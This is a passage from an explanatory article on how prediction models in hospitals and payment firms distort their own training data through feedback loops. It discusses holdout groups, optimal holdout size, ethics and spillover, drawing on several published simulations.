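In another experiment, they set the model's cut-off so that it raised false alarms for 20% of survivors, then updated the model up to 50 times. After each update, they reset the cut-off to give the same false alarm rate in the records. But some false alarms were now recorded as correct, so the actual false alarm rate kept climbing. They measured this on test patients whose outcomes they had not altered, and the AUC for those patients stayed stable. A real hospital would have such patients only if it kept a holdout group.

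The best way to update also depended on the cause of the drift. Earlier researchers had recommended retraining on only the past year of data, because this adapted fastest when the same hospital changed its records system in 2008. When the model's own influence caused the drift, this was one of the worst methods, and retraining on all data since the start was among the best. Sceptical doctors weakened this feedback considerably.

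Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated the opposite loop, in which the model's warnings save patients. They used records of 130,000 patients from the same Boston hospital and five Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. They divided the records into ten periods, trained a model on one, simulated its use in the next and then retrained it. In each simulation, a fixed share of the model's correct warnings changed the recorded outcome from death to survival.

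| Intensive care mortality model, Boston data | No influence | 5% of correct warnings prevent a death |
|---|---|---|
| AUC after one retraining | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Specificity after one retraining | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Average specificity over all retrainings | 0.60 | 0.48 |

Specificity here is the share of survivors the model does not flag when its cut-off is set to catch 90% of deaths. When half of the correct warnings prevented a death, average specificity was 0.41. The drop in specificity was only about one and a half times as large as the drop with a tenth as much influence.

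Neglect may explain part of the table's large drops at low influence. To represent staff overlooking patients whom the model correctly considered safe, the simulation also turned 1% of those patients into deaths. If 100 of every 1,000 patients die, a 5% success rate removes about 4 or 5 deaths from the records. Neglect adds about 4, all among patients who looked healthy, which makes them especially misleading as training data. Vaid and colleagues conclude, however, that retraining harms a model even with little or no neglect.

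They tried two repairs that need no holdout, giving the model data on which patients had been treated because of a forecast and dropping those patients from the training data. Neither fully restored performance, and specificity stayed low. Dropping treated patients removes many of the highest-risk cases, and a hospital that hasn't recorded which forecasts its doctors followed may have to drop everyone the model flagged. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also reject using patients who had a score but no treatment as a "natural" holdout, because doctors may have left them untreated when they looked healthier than their score suggested.

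### How many people to hold out

A larger holdout gives the next model more training data, but it also means that more people go without the current one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues express the total cost as

ℓ(n) = k₁·n + k₂(n)·(N − n),

where N is the number of people in the population and n the number in the holdout. The cost could be the number of deaths or cases of illness. k₁ is the average cost for a person treated without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a person treated with a score that the hospital trained on n held-out people. k₂ falls as n grows, but by less and less.

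The cost is lowest where

k₁ − k₂(n) = (N − n) · |k₂′(n)|.

The left side is the harm from holding out one more person, and the right side is the benefit to everyone else from a slightly better score. If the score's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the best holdout size grows with the square root of the population, so a population four times as large needs a holdout twice as large.

The worked example is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. Aspirin makes it less likely but carries a slight risk of its own, so doctors give it only to women at higher risk. A score called ASPRE helps identify them.

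Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues assumed a region with 80,000 pregnancies a year, a new score every five years and aspirin for the 10% of women with the highest scores. That makes N about 400,000. They counted only cases of pre-eclampsia as harm, and estimated k₁ from published studies at 22 to 24 cases per thousand.

Their main method gave a holdout of 10,271 women (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438), or about 2.6% of the population. With this holdout, they would expect 8,172 cases over five years, compared with roughly 9,000 if nobody had a score. On these figures, the women in the holdout would have between 17 and 32 more cases than if they had been scored. A second method, which assumes less about how k₂ falls, gave a holdout of 13,313 women and 8,164 expected cases. The second holdout is almost a third larger but leads to only 8 fewer cases, so the exact size matters little. They advise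 erring on the large side, because the number of cases can climb steeply if the holdout is too small.

They had no access to the original ASPRE data, so they estimated the score's learning curve on synthetic data. They also write that aspirin reduces the risk to 63% of its untreated level, but their formula uses 37%. If 63% is right, the score prevents fewer cases than they calculate.

The design also suits retraining better than monitoring. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues place the holdout at the end of each five-year period so the new model learns from recent cases. To track exogenous drift, a hospital would have to spread the same number of women over all five years. The holdout would then include about 170 women a month, and about four of them would develop pre-eclampsia, far too few to detect a change from one month to the next.

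### Harm to a few against errors for everyone

People in the holdout go without a tool that the hospital believes would help them. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues concede that this looks "ethically tenuous", but argue that the alternatives are often worse. An inaccurate score harms everyone who relies on it, so the total harm grows in proportion to the population, while the harm from a holdout grows more slowly.

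Suppose a badly updated score causes one extra bad outcome per thousand patients, and having no score causes ten. In a population of 100,000, the bad score causes 100 extra bad outcomes and a holdout of 2,000 causes 20. In a population of a million, the bad score causes 1,000. The holdout grows with the square root of the population, so it has about 6,300 people and causes 63.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove a general version of this for three alternatives: never updating, naive updating, and any other method that leaves a lasting error in the score. The proof assumes that risks drift substantially and that a more accurate score leads to better outcomes. The holdout's cost grows more slowly only if the hospital also updates more often as its population grows, since any score becomes outdated between updates. In a simulation, cost rose steadily with no updating and steeply with naive updating.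 With a holdout, it stayed low except for a spike each time the hospital withheld the score.

This calculation adds up harm across people, but a woman who develops pre-eclampsia in the holdout does not benefit when the next score prevents cases in others. Clinical trials also randomize patients, but doctors usually justify a trial by saying that nobody knows which treatment is better. A hospital that has shown its score to be useful cannot say this, and the more useful the score, the harder a holdout is to justify. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that in some settings nobody can be left without a score, which their formula can represent with an infinite k₁. They consider holdouts easier to justify where the stakes are low, as with tooth decay.

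Adam and colleagues object on practical grounds. They expect clinicians to reject randomized decisions because similar patients might be treated differently, and they expect this to undermine trust in the model.

The ethical objection is weaker when the score's benefit is in doubt. According to Balcarcel and colleagues, few of the many prognostic models for intensive care have improved outcomes for patients. Even a proven score may stop helping after several years of drift, and withholding it then deprives patients of less than withholding it when it was new. In a self-fulfilling loop like the one that Adam and colleagues simulated, the holdout patients may be better off, because no forecast leads doctors to give up on them. A hospital can therefore use the holdout to check whether its score does harm, as well as to update it.

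### Monitoring without a holdout

Feng and colleagues consider how a hospital can monitor a readmission model that doctors use for every patient. After seeing the forecast, the doctor either books a follow-up appointment within five days or discharges the patient without one. Appointments that prevent readmissions make the model look wrong, as successful treatment did in the sepsis example. If appointments halve readmissions, the share of flagged patients who are readmitted (the model's positive predictive value) might drop from 40% to 20%.

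The hospital should therefore monitor a causal quantity, the outcomes patients would have if they all received a given treatment. Feng and colleagues use a model that forecasts a patient's risk separately under each treatment, so the hospital can check each forecast against outcomes under that treatment. They compare three quantities.

| What the hospital monitors | Causal quantity | What it needs if doctors choose the treatment |
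|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values | How often a prediction would be right if everyone received a given treatment | Some patients of every type on each treatment, no unrecorded reasons for the choice, and a preliminary study of doctors' habits |
| Predictive values by subgroup | The same, within groups named in advance | The same, though the hospital can give less weight to groups that nearly always get one treatment |
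| Overconfident forecasts | How much more extreme a forecast is than the true risk under the given treatment | No unrecorded reasons for the choice |

To estimate the first two, the hospital weights each patient by one over the probability of the treatment they received, as payment firms do with released payments. The hospital knows these probabilities if it randomizes the treatment, but otherwise it has to estimate them from doctors' past choices. Estimating them works poorly for a good model, because doctors who trust the model may treat nearly all high-risk patients, leaving almost no untreated ones for comparison. The third quantity needs no weights, but it is harder to interpret because an alarm might only mean that the model was badly calibrated for a small group from the start.

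For each quantity, the hospital adds up the shortfalls from the promised performance over time and raises an alarm when the total crosses a limit. Feng and colleagues simulated 4,000 patients, with a sudden change in risk after the 500th. They varied how large the change was, which treatment it affected, and whether it affected all patients or only some.

Monitoring the raw predictive values detected a change in the whole population fastest, but only because these values had already fallen when doctors started to use the model. In other cases, it was among the slowest methods. Of the methods that corrected for treatment, checking for overconfident forecasts was consistently the most likely to detect the change.

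Randomizing the treatment sped up detection when the change affected patients with a follow-up appointment, but slowed it when the change affected patients without one, because doctors left more patients without appointments when they chose for themselves. Randomized data and ordinary records worked about equally well for detecting overconfident forecasts. Feng and colleagues conclude that a hospital like this one could reasonably monitor overconfidence using ordinary records. This recommendation assumes that doctors do not act on anything the records omit, such as how frail a patient looks, and the simulations do not test what happens if they do.

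These plans also have a narrower use than a holdout. An alarm that persists after the correction for treatment points to a change in patients' underlying risk, which is usually exogenous, but it doesn't measure how much error the deployment caused. The correction also covers only the choice of treatment, and Feng and colleagues list other ways a model can disturb its data, such as patients leaving the hospital because they distrust it.

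### When the holdout reacts too

Holdouts are least reliable where people react to the system as a whole. A fraudster who learns what a payment firm's model catches will change tactics for every card he uses, because he can't tell which payments the firm has held out. Borrowers who open extra credit lines to raise their score under a new model do so before the lender assigns them to a group.

Suppose instead that the errors of 10%, 12% and 16% belong to a fraud model. Without the model, the error would have risen only to 10.5%. The other 1.5 points of the holdout's rise come from new tactics that fraudsters adopted because of the model.

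| | Estimate from the holdout | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Exogenous drift | 2 points | 0.5 points |
| Self-induced drift | 4 points | 5.5 points |

The firm would attribute a third of its loss to the outside world, when the true share is a twelfth. If the model's only effect were to change fraudsters' tactics, both groups would have the same error and the firm would find no self-induced drift.

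Spillover also happens in hospitals. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues note that doctors may learn how a score behaves and apply that knowledge to patients who have no score. They don't consider this serious, because a lasting change in doctors' habits can count as part of the drift that the next model has to learn. That is sensible for updating a score, but a hospital that used the same reasoning to find out why its old score became less accurate would count an effect of the score as exogenous drift.

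Spillover can also exaggerate the model's effect. If a hospital has a fixed number of follow-up appointments and gives more of them to flagged patients, holdout patients get fewer than they would have without the model. More holdout patients are then readmitted, and the gap between the groups overstates how many readmissions the model prevents.

A second model can also cause contamination. Vaid and colleagues simulated a hospital that deployed a model to predict kidney injury and later trained another to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the second model's training data, 404 followed a kidney injury. When half of the kidney model's correct warnings worked, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the records, and the new model's specificity dropped from 0.63 to 0.54. A holdout for the mortality model would not prevent this, because the kidney model would still influence its patients. This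 drift is exogenous to the mortality model, as the effects of Google's search changes were to its flu model.

To reduce spillover, an operator can hold out whole groups of people who influence each other. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest assigning some doctors only to holdout patients and others only to scored ones. A hospital chain could withhold the score from entire hospitals, and a lender from entire regions. Holding out whole groups makes estimates less precise, because people in the same place share a local economy or staff. If the holdout consists of 20 hospitals with 500 patients each, and 2% of the variation in outcomes lies between hospitals, its 10,000 patients provide about as much information as 900 patients drawn individually. If a lender has only six regions, a factory closure in one holdout region could also look like exogenous drift everywhere.

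Holding out periods of time avoids comparing different places. A firm could switch the model off in randomly chosen weeks, so that outside changes affect weeks with and without the model equally on average. But fraudsters won't abandon their new tactics in a single week without the model, so short breaks leave most of the spillover in place. Longer breaks would give them time to change back, but would let more fraud through and leave fewer periods to compare.

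A firm can estimate the spillover by varying the share of cases it holds out. Suppose that in some randomly chosen regions the model handles 95% of payments, and the holdout's error is 12.0%. In others, it handles half, and the holdout's error is 11.3%. If all the drift were exogenous, the two errors would match apart from chance. Extending a straight line through them to the point where the model handles no payments gives an error of about 10.5%, which is the exogenous level in this example. The estimate assumes that the holdout's error changes linearly with the share of payments the model handles, and that fraudsters stay in one region.

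Online fraudsters mostly don't stay within one region, so a payment firm may have no region that its model doesn't affect. If spillover raises the holdout's error, as it does here, the firm can still treat the holdout's 2-point loss of accuracy as an upper limit on the loss due to exogenous drift.
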